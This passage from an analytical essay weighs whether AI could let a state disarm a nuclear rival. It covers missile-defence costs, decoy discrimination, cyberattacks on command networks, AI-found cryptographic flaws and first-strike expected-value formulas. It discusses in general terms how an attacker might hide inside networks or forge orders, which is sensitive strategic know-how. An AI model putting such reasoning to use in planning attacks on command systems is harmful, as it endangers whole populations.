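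Guetlein expects the programme to cost $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, puts the cost of a system that would roughly meet the requirements of Trump's order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods and perhaps different equipment, since the Pentagon hasn't published its design. Interceptors in orbit probably account for most of the gap, because the CBO's total would fall to $448 billion without them (Defense One, 2026).

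A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion system. The system could engage everything North Korea might launch, or a small Russian or Chinese attack, but the CBO warned, in a passage that Breaking Defense quotes, that "'fully engage' is not the same as 'fully defeat'".

The programme has had several setbacks this autumn. Senate appropriators cut the request for 2027 from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, according to *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* from the Cato Institute, which opposes the project. The Pentagon has dropped several companies from parts of the competition to build space interceptors, including SpaceX from the part for coordination software. *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian report in Adevărul based on Bloomberg's, adds that Guetlein won't go ahead with the interceptors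 unless they become affordable. The replacement for today's ground-based interceptors is 18 months late, and its manufacturer is aiming for 2030, according to Defense One's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026).

### Could AI tell a warhead from a balloon?

AI could probably help most by telling warheads from decoys. A kill vehicle first detects the objects around a warhead as points of light about a minute before impact, and it can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. It compares what it detects with stored data on how the warhead should look. A better system would follow every object for many minutes with radar and infrared sensors, and AI could look for small differences in how the objects spin, reflect radar or give off heat. It could also track hundreds of objects at once and send the results to interceptors already in flight.

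But the enemy controls what the defence can observe. It can put the real warhead inside a balloon and release empty balloons beside it, or give every object a different shape, coating and temperature so that none stands out. The American Physical Society thinks a country could test the balloons well enough in a laboratory, where no foreign sensor would observe them. As with decoy trucks, AI would then have no examples to learn from before a war. A state with much better AI might be able to steal the designs, but the enemy could change the decoys if it suspected a theft.

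The alternative is to shoot at everything. If 50 warheads each came with ten convincing balloons, the defence would face 550 objects and need 2,200 interceptors at four shots each. Today's interceptors cost about $70 million apiece, so that would come to $154 billion. If AI cut the price tenfold, the total would be about $15 billion, which a superpower could easily afford. But balloons are cheap, so the attacker could use a hundred per warhead, and the defence would then need about 20,000 interceptors.

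An enemy can also attack the defence itself. American interceptors depend on a small number of large radars, some of which shorter-range missiles could reach. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 km wide, and it would be difficult to track anything behind it by radar. In 1963 the Pentagon studied clouds at least ten times thinner than this and found that they shifted the apparent position of a warhead by an average of 4 km. Higher-frequency radars would be less affected, but picking out the warhead would still be harder. AI might correct some of the distortion, but not the loss of signal. A retaliating state could use its first warhead to create such a cloud and send the others through behind it.

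### What if interceptors became cheap?

Pimpale argues that AI could make interceptors cheap enough for a superpower to afford thousands of ground-based ones and about 100,000 in orbit. The argument relies more on this lower cost than on cleverer interceptors.

Pimpale supports this with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. AI could do much of both. But if both became free and nothing else changed, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. In an illustration Pimpale gives, the cost of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, which would reverse the cost-exchange ratio (what one side must spend to cancel each unit of the other's spending). A hundredfold fall would need huge savings in production too.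 Some of those savings are possible, because the price of many components is mostly engineering and testing. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

Cheaper rockets alone won't be enough. The CBO assumed a launch price well below today's and found that launches made up less than 5 per cent of the cost of the space layer, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Most of the cost is the satellites, which average $22 million each and last only about five years because the thin air at their altitude drags them down. To maintain 100,000, a country would have to replace 20,000 a year, at a cost of $440 billion. If AI made them ten times cheaper, the bill would be $44 billion, or about 4 per cent of what Senate appropriators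 have proposed for American defence and intelligence in 2027. Pimpale's claim about affordability therefore seems reasonable if AI can make satellites that much cheaper.

It is less clear how many missiles 100,000 interceptors could stop. Satellites in low orbit can't hover over a launch site, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to intercept a launch. The CBO estimated that taking two shots at each of ten missiles launched together would require 7,800 interceptors. The American Physical Society assumed faster-burning missiles and estimated that even one shot at each of ten would require 16,000. At those ratios, 100,000 interceptors could engage roughly 60 to 130 missiles launched at the same time from one area. Both estimates are for launches by a smaller power such as North Korea, so they are only a rough guide to Russia or China. Still, a constellation of this size might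 cope with those of Russia's 324 long-range land-based missiles that survived a first strike, but not with all 324.

AI could reduce the number of interceptors needed by saving time. The figure of 16,000 assumes that the system fires almost automatically. If people take 30 seconds to decide, each interceptor has less time to fly and covers a smaller area, so the number needed rises to 36,000. A fast and reliable AI system could avoid the need for those extra 20,000 interceptors, but a government would have to let software fire weapons over Russia or China before anyone had checked whether the launch was real.

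Missiles launched from submarines are again the hardest to intercept. War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, also by Lamb and Grego, estimates that a space-based system couldn't confidently fire until at least 75 seconds after a launch. A submarine's missile can already reach some American cities after burning for about 100 seconds, so an interceptor would have at most about 25 seconds to reach it. At the acceleration the American Physical Society assumes, the interceptor would travel about 30 km in that time, but it would start from an orbit at least 300 km up. AI could shorten the 75 seconds, though the system would still have to wait until the missile was visible and its direction was clear. A missile fired from the protected waters near Russia or China would probably have to burn for longer to cover the distance, so the defence would have a better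 chance of stopping it.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, conclude that space interceptors would be expensive and brittle, because Russia and China could easily field effective countermeasures. Pimpale answers that a country with much better AI could respond to each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. That may be true of software, but it is less convincing when the countermeasure is a rocket that burns out sooner, because the defender would have to redesign or greatly enlarge a constellation of interceptors already in orbit.

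Lamb and Grego see no prospect of an effective defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. The American Physical Society's detailed forecast covers only North Korean missiles, over a period of 15 years. If AI sped up the relevant research and engineering tenfold, 15 years of progress would take 18 months, and the forecast would be of little use after that. AI might solve the problems that depend on cost and reliability, but those that depend on burn times and orbits would remain.

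### Mopping up after a first strike

A defence that would be hopeless against Russia's full arsenal might be useful against what was left of it. If a first strike destroys a fraction s of N warheads and the defence then stops a fraction d of the rest, the average number that arrive is

N × (1 − s) × (1 − d)

If N is Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, a first strike that destroyed 97 per cent would leave about 54. A defence that stopped 97 per cent of the full force would also let about 54 through. With both, fewer than two would arrive on average. The chance that none arrived would still be only about 19 per cent, so this combination might suit a government that wanted to limit damage but not one that needed to escape unharmed.

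A first strike would also help the attacker's missile defence in ways the formula leaves out. The attacker would choose the day, so it could put its ships, radars and satellites in the best positions beforehand. The victim would have fewer weapons left for attacking those radars and satellites. The victim might also launch its surviving missiles at different times, which strategists call a ragged retaliation. Interceptors in orbit could stop this much more easily than a single salvo, because fresh ones move into position about every 200 seconds. Ten missiles launched together would require 16,000 interceptors, but ten launched more than 200 seconds apart would require little more than the 1,600 needed for one.

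If a submarine survived a first strike, however, its crew could launch all its missiles in quick succession without coordinating with anyone, and any decoys would already be on board. A defence that worked well against missiles from a few scattered trucks could still fail against those from one submarine.

The American Physical Society reports that the United States planned to have 60 ships able to carry a newer interceptor, the SM-3 IIA, which hit a target of intercontinental range in a 2020 test under favourable conditions. With those ships, the United States would have far more interceptors than the number of missiles China could expect to have left after an American first strike. The same decoys could fool these interceptors, but Chinese planners can't be sure of that, and the Society thinks this gives China a reason to build more missiles.

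### Ways round a shield

Fearon argues that even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is already developing one called Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle. Missile interceptors could not stop it, and its warhead is large enough to destroy a coastal city.

Vladimir Putin announced Poseidon in 2018 as part of Russia's response to American missile defence. He also announced Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could approach from any direction, and Avangard, which glides and manoeuvres towards its target. According to War on the Rocks, China has demonstrated technology for putting a warhead into orbit and bringing it down from a direction that American radars don't cover. A state could in principle also smuggle a bomb into a rival's port before a war began.

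These weapons don't need to be fast. A Poseidon that arrived a day after the war would be as much of a punishment as a missile that arrived in half an hour, provided the attacker had expected it and cared.

Alternatives to ballistic missiles still need to survive the first strike, which weakens Fearon's point. A few Poseidons in port would be as easy to destroy as any other submarine there. Some alternatives are also easier to stop than ballistic missiles. Iran launched about 30 cruise missiles in its attack on Israel, and all of them failed or were shot down. But Israel had been warned, and an unexpected cruise missile is much harder to intercept.

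Unlike a missile submarine, Poseidon has to come to the AI leader's own coast, where the leader can more easily maintain seabed sensors. But a Poseidon moving slowly would still be hard to hear, and for as long as any of these weapons might be at sea, the leader would have to guard every coastal city it wasn't prepared to lose.

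## Could AI stop a retaliation order from being given or received?

An attacker that can't find a rival's submarines or shoot down their missiles might still try to stop the crews from receiving an order to fire. That order usually comes from one person or a handful of people, who may have to give it while bombs are landing on their capital. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyberattacks on the command network are the most plausible way for AI to help the attacker, and the hardest to assess.

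### From warning to launch

To retaliate against a nuclear attack, a state has to detect the attack, assess whether it is real, decide how to respond, transmit the order and execute it. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the American command and control chain, while the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250. The table shows roughly which parts of the chain depend on computers.

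| Link | What has to happen | Mostly digital | Bunkers, aircraft, paper and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Spot a launch or an explosion | Infrared satellites, radars, detonation detectors | Eyewitness reports of explosions |
| Assess | Work out whether the attack is real | Software that combines the data and tracks missiles | Duty officers |
| Decide | Choose a response | Secure conference calls | Leaders and their successors, in bunkers or command aircraft |
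| Transmit | Get the order to the forces | Satellites, cables, encrypted radio | Aircraft that can relay orders, printed codes |
| Execute | Check the order and fire | Launch and guidance equipment | Crews, and the codes in their safes |

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may give an opinion, but they must then pass the order on (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024).

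Early detection matters mainly to a government that wants to launch before an attack lands, because a country that has already been hit will know it without satellites. An attacker that only blinded the sensors would therefore prevent little more than launch on warning. To prevent retaliation altogether, it would have to stop the leaders from deciding to retaliate, stop the order from reaching the crews, or stop the crews from carrying it out.

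Some of these links are physically well protected. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI offers an attacker little help against them, because the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them. Command aircraft rely on being hard to track. The Earth's curvature hides an aircraft at 10,000 metres from ground radar more than about 400 km away, but not from a large constellation of radar satellites, so this protection could weaken.

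Submarines are the hardest forces to reach with an order. Seawater blocks ordinary radio, so navies transmit at very low frequencies, which penetrate a short way below the surface. In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, former Pentagon official John Harvey (2024) sets two priorities for modernising the US system, which dates from the Cold War. One is to repair what planners call the "thin line", the minimum set of links that should keep working through a nuclear war.

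### AI, software flaws and codes

AI has become very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July 2026, describes a model called Claude Mythos Preview that could independently find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of programs. In late August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Days later, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest abilities at first.

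AI is also getting better at breaking cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In July, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. They also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

More serious results came on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models at each company had exposed flaws in some of the codes used to secure internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there all along. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the main American "post-quantum" standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They told the government, restricted access to the findings and didn't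 publish their methods. Both are rushing to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. But in a joint statement with two other agencies, it said that recent AI advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. Both statements can be true if the danger lies mostly in systems that owners are slow to replace. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that the NSA's advice of 2 December covers military command and control.

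### Would this work on an isolated network?

Breaking a code lets an outsider read a message or forge one, but it doesn't stop a genuine message from arriving. A submarine crew would still receive a launch order that an enemy had decoded.

Forgery is a bigger worry, since an enemy might send a false order to stand down. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. A truly random code has no mathematical structure to exploit. If a crew accepts an order only when it carries the next six-digit number on its list, a forger without the list has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, however good the forger's AI. An enemy could still steal the list or corrupt somebody who has it. Fearon doubts that nuclear weapons would be among our five worst problems if AI could brainwash or blackmail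 people in the chain of command, but admits to having no answer to that threat.

Nuclear networks are also at least partly "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to the internet or other outside networks. An attacker who knows about a flaw therefore still needs a way to reach the machine. A model that finds flaws in widely available software also can't examine secret military software unless somebody steals a copy. Fearon thinks states should isolate nuclear networks much more rigorously as AI improves.

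But isolated systems still need repairs, spare parts and software updates. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges even though their controllers weren't connected to the internet. The cryptographic findings could matter here because equipment often uses a digital signature to check that an update is genuine. The NSA wants owners to prioritize these signatures because the hardware that checks them may be impossible to change after purchase. New commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant methods from 2027, but older equipment may stay in use until 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.

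Outsiders don't know whether any country's nuclear command network relies on the weakened methods, and the public evidence doesn't show that AI can read or forge a launch order. But mathematics that people had trusted for years can fail without warning, and the next laboratory to discover such a failure might not announce it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the timing was somewhat lucky, because the world was already replacing its older codes when AI became good at attacking them.

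### What would a delay be worth?

Fearon argues that if an attacker did get in and shut down part of the network, the effect would be temporary because the victim could repair the damage. To remove the threat permanently, the attacker would then have to physically attack the weapons or overthrow the government. Winter-Levy likewise thinks a cyberattack might give the attacker time to carry out the other parts of a first strike.

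Even a short delay could leave some forces exposed to attack. China's planned early warning counterstrike depends on firing within the half-hour or so that an attacking missile takes to arrive. If the order came 30 minutes late, China's missiles would still be in their silos when the attacker's warheads landed. The same delay could keep missile trucks in their garrisons and bombers on their runways.

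Waiting for an order adds very little to the risk that a submarine at sea will be found. The table gives the chance of finding a particular submarine while its crew waits. It uses the formula from Stefanick's hypothetical hunt for five submarines, with a sweep time of 63 days, or about six days if the detection range is ten times as great.

| Length of delay | Original sensors | Ten times the range |
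|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 1 day | 1.6% | 15% |
| 1 week | 11% | 67% |
| 30 days | 38% | 99% |

Even with the better sensors and a week's delay, an attacker would have only about a 14 per cent chance of finding all five submarines. The attacker would therefore need to keep the crews without orders for weeks, which is much harder than confusing a government for half an hour.

Disrupting communications could also help missile defences. If surviving units received their orders at different times, or had to decide for themselves, their retaliation would probably be uncoordinated and so easier to intercept. But an attacker that only interrupted a rival's communications would gain nothing, and it would reveal that it had access, which would lead the rival to look for the flaw.

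### Why it is hard to silence everyone

States build their networks so that orders can travel by several routes. Winter-Levy says these routes use different frequencies and software, and some may not be digital. If an attacker had an 80 per cent chance of cutting each route, and the routes failed independently, it would have a 33 per cent chance of cutting all the routes in a network of five and an 11 per cent chance in a network of ten.

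AI could find a flaw that several routes share, which would make these numbers too optimistic for the defender. Ten radios that run the same faulty program may count as only one route. Variety therefore matters more than quantity, and old equipment may be useful because it has nothing in common with the new.

The attacker also has to avoid discovery. Winter-Levy expects that such an operation would need persistent access, with the attacker staying inside the network until the day of the attack. Suppose the attacker has hidden software in ten separate networks, and the defenders have a 1 per cent chance each month of discovering any one intrusion. Over a year, the chance that they discover at least one is about 70 per cent. They might then conclude that a nuclear attack was coming, disperse their forces and prepare to fire. A faster AI could reduce this risk by entering and acting within hours,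 but it would have less time to learn how the network worked.

The attacker also can't test its software on the real network without risking the same alarm, so it must build a model of the target. That model will be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most secret systems in the world.

Defenders will use AI as well. In an open letter in August, the companies said AI was already helping to fix weaknesses that had built up for years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon was adding AI to the cybersecurity of its nuclear command system, though this wasn't its main use of AI. Defenders can also inspect their own software at leisure, which an attacker may never be able to do. This advantage would shrink if the attacker's AI were far better.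 A Russian or Chinese agency is unlikely to be among OpenAI's trusted testers, but it could use open-weight models that are a few months behind.

More AI inside the network could also create new weaknesses. American early-warning systems are already partly automated, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) notes that AI could improve how they process and check information. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi mentioned a concern that an enemy could feed such tools fake information. But he thought scholars had perhaps overstated cyber weaknesses, given how slowly AI was entering nuclear decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* is more worried and calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country.

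US rivals have some reason to take the threat seriously. Since at least 2014, American commanders have shown interest in "left of launch" methods, which would stop a missile before it launches, including by non-physical means. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term to a memo between the heads of the Army and Navy. The memo concerned missile defence, but a method that could stop a first strike might also stop retaliation.

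Fearon argues that cyber conflict also favours caution because, if both sides may have penetrated each other's systems, neither can be sure that its own complicated operation will work. A state that secretly cleaned its own networks while disabling its rival's would escape this problem, at least for a while. Fearon doesn't know whether AI could make that possible.

### Britain's letters of last resort

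Some states have also arranged for retaliation to go ahead after their leaders are dead. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens for instructions after concluding, through set procedures, that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The instructions may be to retaliate, but only the prime minister knows them before the letter is opened. Prime ministers write the letters by hand, and officials destroy them unread when a new prime minister takes over.

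An attacker therefore gains little by killing the British government or cutting its communications. The decision is already written in a letter aboard the submarine, and a long silence from London could be one reason for the commander to open the safe. Britain can still deter an attacker that doesn't know what the letter says. If the attacker thought there was an even chance that the letter ordered retaliation, then under the formula for critical risk it should attack only if it valued the gain at least as much as it feared some 40 warheads.

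A commander could wrongly conclude that the capital has been destroyed, since a broken receiver would produce the same silence. An enemy that jammed the signals could therefore provoke a mistaken retaliation against itself. British crews can also fire without a code from London, so the arrangement places great trust in their discipline and judgement. But an undetected submarine doesn't need to fire within minutes, so its crew has plenty of time to check.

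### Russia's Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, and Russia is believed to have kept it. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically if the national leadership had been destroyed, but most detailed accounts include a human step. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the high command had stopped answering, officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that, while in flight, would broadcast the firing order to missiles across the country.

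Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, told ChinaTalk that Moscow built an automated system because it didn't trust its people to carry out a launch order. McGuire thinks the United States needs one much less, because its officers train to follow a presidential order and it has planned extensively for losing its leaders. A better reason for having such a system is that a leader who knows retaliation will follow even after his death can wait when a warning might be false.

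Perimeter would therefore make a strike on the Russian leadership less attractive, and might make a mistaken launch on warning less likely. Using automated launch to threaten a rival during a dispute is a separate matter. But Perimeter would also add a new way for a war to start by accident. Another War on the Rocks article points out that early-warning systems falsely reported attacks several times during the Cold War, and that people caught the errors. Automating more of the process leaves fewer people to catch them.

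A cyberattack could make such an accident more likely. Suppose that, during a crisis, there is a one in 1,000 chance of a false report of nuclear explosions and an independent one in 100 chance that communications with the high command fail. The chance of both is then one in 100,000. If an enemy cut those communications, the chance would rise to one in 1,000, and the officers in the bunker could not check the report with the high command.

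## How sure would an attacker have to be?

To disarm a rival, a government would have to find, hit and disable many different forces at about the same time. Each part of the attack might be likely to work, but the attack succeeds only if nearly every part does. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the attacker would need to be close to 100 per cent certain. Whether that is right depends on what the government hopes to gain and what it fears will happen if it waits.

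### Multiplying small risks

Suppose an attacker has the same chance, p, of destroying each of 100 targets. If the result at one target doesn't affect the others, the chance of destroying all of them is p^100. That is 37 per cent when p is 0.99 and 90 per cent when p is 0.999. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a p of 0.9999.

An attacker with a p of 0.99 would usually fail narrowly. There is a 37 per cent chance that exactly one target survives, and only an 8 per cent chance that three or more do. But a single surviving missile submarine may carry about 100 warheads.

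The attacker can improve its odds by firing at every target twice. If the second shot also has a 99 per cent chance of destroying the target, and the causes of failure are unrelated to those of the first, p rises to 0.9999. A state with plenty of warheads can therefore manage ordinary unreliability, such as a missile engine that doesn't start.

### When one mistake spoils every shot

An attacker's shots, like missile interceptors, can all fail for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. A program that mistakes a new kind of decoy for a missile launcher will make the same mistake across the whole country. If the attacker's list of submarines is missing one, extra warheads can't make up for it.

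Shared causes of failure can make complete success more likely. Imagine two attackers, each with a 99 per cent chance of destroying any given target. The first attacker's failures are independent, so it has the 37 per cent chance of complete success given above. The second attacker's failures would all come from a single mistake, so it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying everything and a 1 per cent chance of destroying nothing. On average, one target in 100 survives in both cases. The second attacker has a better chance of escaping retaliation, but also a 1 per cent chance of facing its rival's entire arsenal.

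The trouble is knowing that the 1 per cent really is 1 per cent. A government can measure how often its missiles fail by firing some of them, but it has no similar way to measure how often its whole understanding of a rival is wrong. Suppose advisers tell a president that a strike has a 99 per cent chance of success. The president thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they have overlooked something important, in which case the true figure would be 50 per cent. The overall chance of success is then

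0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.94

The risk of failure has risen from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent, and most of it now comes from doubt about the advice.

### What would winning have to be worth?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for when a first strike becomes worthwhile. The paper is mainly about a "suicide region" in the race to build AGI, and Tan uses the nuclear standoff as a comparison. Let π be the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of attacking, which the attacker pays whatever happens. The expected value of attacking is

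πV − (1 − π)D − I

Tan assumes that a state that waits stays safe, so waiting is worth zero. The attacker is indifferent when the two options are equal, which gives

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

A rational government attacks only if the value it places on winning exceeds this threshold. The table shows the threshold when D is 100 and I is 1.

| Chance of success (π) | Winning must be worth more than |
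|---|---|
| 37% | 173 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12.2 |
| 94% | 7.4 |
| 99% | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 |

The president's doubts about the advisers therefore raise the threshold from 2.0 to 7.4. The 37 per cent row is too pessimistic for the attack on 100 targets, because the formula counts every failure as a full retaliation, and that attack would usually leave only one or two targets intact. How much this matters depends on whether losing two cities is much better than losing twenty, which is disputed.

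The formula can also give the certainty a government needs for a prize of a given value:

π = (D + I) / (D + V)

With the same D and I, a government that valued winning at 10 would need to be 92 per cent sure. One that valued it at 100, as much as avoiding nuclear retaliation, would need only slightly better than even odds. So the near-certainty that Winter-Levy describes isn't a fixed requirement. It holds for prizes worth much less than the attacker's own cities, which might not include permanent dominance. (If I is zero, the highest acceptable chance of failure is V/(V + D), which is the same expression as critical risk.)

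Winter-Levy offers a reason to expect leaders to put V well below D. They know what a nuclear war would look like, but they can only guess at life in a world where another country has won the AI race, and that life might not be so bad.

As π approaches 1, retaliation matters less and the other losses from attacking, I, matter more. At 99 per cent, the expected damage from retaliation is only 1, but if I rose from 1 to 20, winning would have to be worth more than 21. Those losses include much more than the weapons used, since even a perfect strike could spread fallout, disrupt the world economy and turn other governments against the attacker.

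### Attacking out of fear

The formula's most serious weakness is that it assumes waiting is safe. CSIS argues that stable deterrence has depended equally on secure second strikes and on neither side having a reason to strike first for fear of being attacked.

Fear can be added by giving waiting a cost. Let q be the chance that the rival will strike first if the state holds back, and L the damage that strike would do. Waiting is then worth −qL, and the threshold becomes

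V = (I + (1 − π)D − qL) / π

Suppose D and L are both 100, I is 1 and the state has a 90 per cent chance of disarming its rival. If the state has no fear of being attacked, it would strike only if winning were worth more than 12.2. That threshold falls to 6.7 if the state sees a 5 per cent chance of being struck first, and to 1.1 if it sees a 10 per cent chance. Above 11 per cent, the state would attack even if it gained nothing by winning.

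A state with only a 10 per cent chance of disarming its rival would have to be more than 91 per cent sure of being attacked before it struck first. Fear is therefore a stronger motive for the AI leader than for the state that is behind. Even a leader that did not want a war might strike because it expected a frightened rival to fire before losing its weapons.

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that a premeditated first strike is unlikely and that this kind of mutual fear in a crisis is more dangerous. That seems right, because a crisis can raise q within hours, while π changes slowly. In calmer times, a leader whose chances were improving would have good reason to wait, unless they expected their rival to fix the weakness first.

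### Could an AI know the odds?

Fearon doubts that any AI could estimate π reliably. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, which depend on sensors, missiles and people all working as intended, and nobody could test it beforehand. He contrasts it with a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but runs every day, so its operators have plenty of experience with what goes wrong.

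He adds that some things are unpredictable however clever the predictor is. A general who chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private can't give the choice away before issuing the order, and a submarine captain could choose a course the same way. *The Power of Intelligence* makes a similar argument from chaos theory, in which uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until it affects the movement of large objects.

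These limits apply to prediction, and an attacker may not need to predict very much. Choosing a submarine's course by coin toss can hide where it will go next, but not where it is now if somebody is already following it. The weather is also chaotic, but forecasters can usually tell whether a road will be under cloud in an hour. The forum post *superintelligence is not omniscience* accepts the claim in its title, but argues that an AI could fall far short of omniscience and still be vastly more capable than people. Randomness would help most while an attacker's missiles were in flight, when a truck driver could choose turns at random.

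Fearon's point about experience is harder to answer. An AI might well be able to carry out a successful strike even if no one, including the AI, had good reason to believe beforehand that it would succeed.

### Are some problems too hard for any computer?

Edward Geist of RAND goes further than Fearon. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that results in theoretical computer science show that no computer, however powerful, could reliably give commanders the complete picture they would need. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) explains that Geist makes two separate arguments.

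A sensor may be faulty and a spy's report may be a trick, so Geist argues that anyone combining them needs a theory of which ones to discount. That theory has to come from outside the data, and if it is wrong, more computing power won't correct it. He also thinks people have long expected too much of military computers. A review in Insight Turkey describes how he traces the hope of total awareness back to an American air defence network of the 1950s. In 1996, Lin recounts, the head of the US Air Force predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to track and target anything moving on the earth's surface, but missile trucks can still hide under netting.

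Geist's other argument is about computational complexity, or how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Suppose two satellites each detect 20 vehicles and a computer has to work out which detections are of the same vehicle. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair them. A computer that checked a billion billion a second would finish in under three seconds. With 30 vehicles, the same computer would need more than eight million years.

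Nobody would do it that way, because a well-known shortcut exists for matching two sets of detections. But with three or more sets, no known method is both exact and fast in every case. According to Lin, Geist thinks that adding sensors can rule out false pictures of the battlefield while making the true one harder to compute. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), by Geist and Alvin Moon, extends this approach into a framework for identifying limits on AGI, including those set by the laws of physics.

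An attacker might not need a method that works "in every case." *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that a typical hardness result rules out a fast method that solves every version of a problem. The version an attacker faces might be easy. Lin makes the same point and adds that designers who know the battlefield well might be able to show that the worst cases won't arise. This is harder to show in war than in most uses of computers, because the enemy can add decoys and false signals to make the problem worse.

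An attacker might also settle for an approximate answer. Computer scientists can sometimes guarantee that a fast method will find a solution within a fixed factor of the best one, such as at least half as good, although *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that some problems resist even good approximations. An approximate answer can be good enough if the attacker has warheads to spare. When software can't tell which of three vehicles is the launcher, the attacker can hit all three. But without spare warheads, an attacker whose answer is 95 per cent right would miss five launchers in 100. That might be acceptable if the aim is to limit damage, but disastrous if it is to prevent retaliation.

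Geist's argument about data seems stronger than his argument about complexity. Even a perfect computation gives only the picture that best fits the reports, and good decoys can make that picture false. Winter-Levy mentions the complexity argument but isn't sure he would go as far as Geist either.

An attacker may also be able to avoid the hard problem altogether. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that a very intelligent AI might find unexpected ways to invalidate the assumptions behind limits of this kind, though it probably wouldn't break the limits themselves. Stealing a rival's patrol schedules would be one way to invalidate those assumptions.

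Defenders can still use such limits. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, describe two people who protect their messages from an increasingly capable AI by moving their keys offline and eventually using truly random codes. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope this would slow the AI down and make it more likely to be caught, though they don't claim it would be unbreakable. Either delay or detection could be enough to ruin a surprise first strike.

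### Could simulation replace testing?

There have been no disarming strikes, so a simulation of one can't be checked against real data. Governments already trust simulations of some other things they can't test. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, it relied for decades on computer models and laboratory experiments to check that its warheads would work. But it could compare the models with data from more than 1,000 real explosions.

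AI could probably simulate the physical parts of a strike very well, such as how a warhead damages a silo, but the rival's behaviour is much harder to model. For cyber operations, even the technical side may be hard to model. *Deterrence Stability in the Cyber Age* (Geist, 2015) argued that poor information would probably prevent anyone from building a cyber version of the Cold War models of nuclear exchanges. AI might help by stealing more information, but the attacker would still have to know whether that information was complete and up to date.

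Fearon may underestimate how much of a strike an attacker could test in pieces, though. The attacker could practise against its own submarines and trucks. It could also have an AI predict a rival submarine's location each day, then check the answer against an independent source, such as a spy or a submarine already following the target. If the checks were independent of one another, about 300 correct answers in a row would give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below 1 per cent. It would take about 3,000 to give the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1 per cent, the level at which an attack on 100 targets has a 90 per cent chance of complete success.

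A patient attacker could collect that much evidence. But the evidence would show only how well the system worked in peacetime, before the rival had used the decoys and tactics it was saving for a war. It also wouldn't show whether the parts of the plan would work together.

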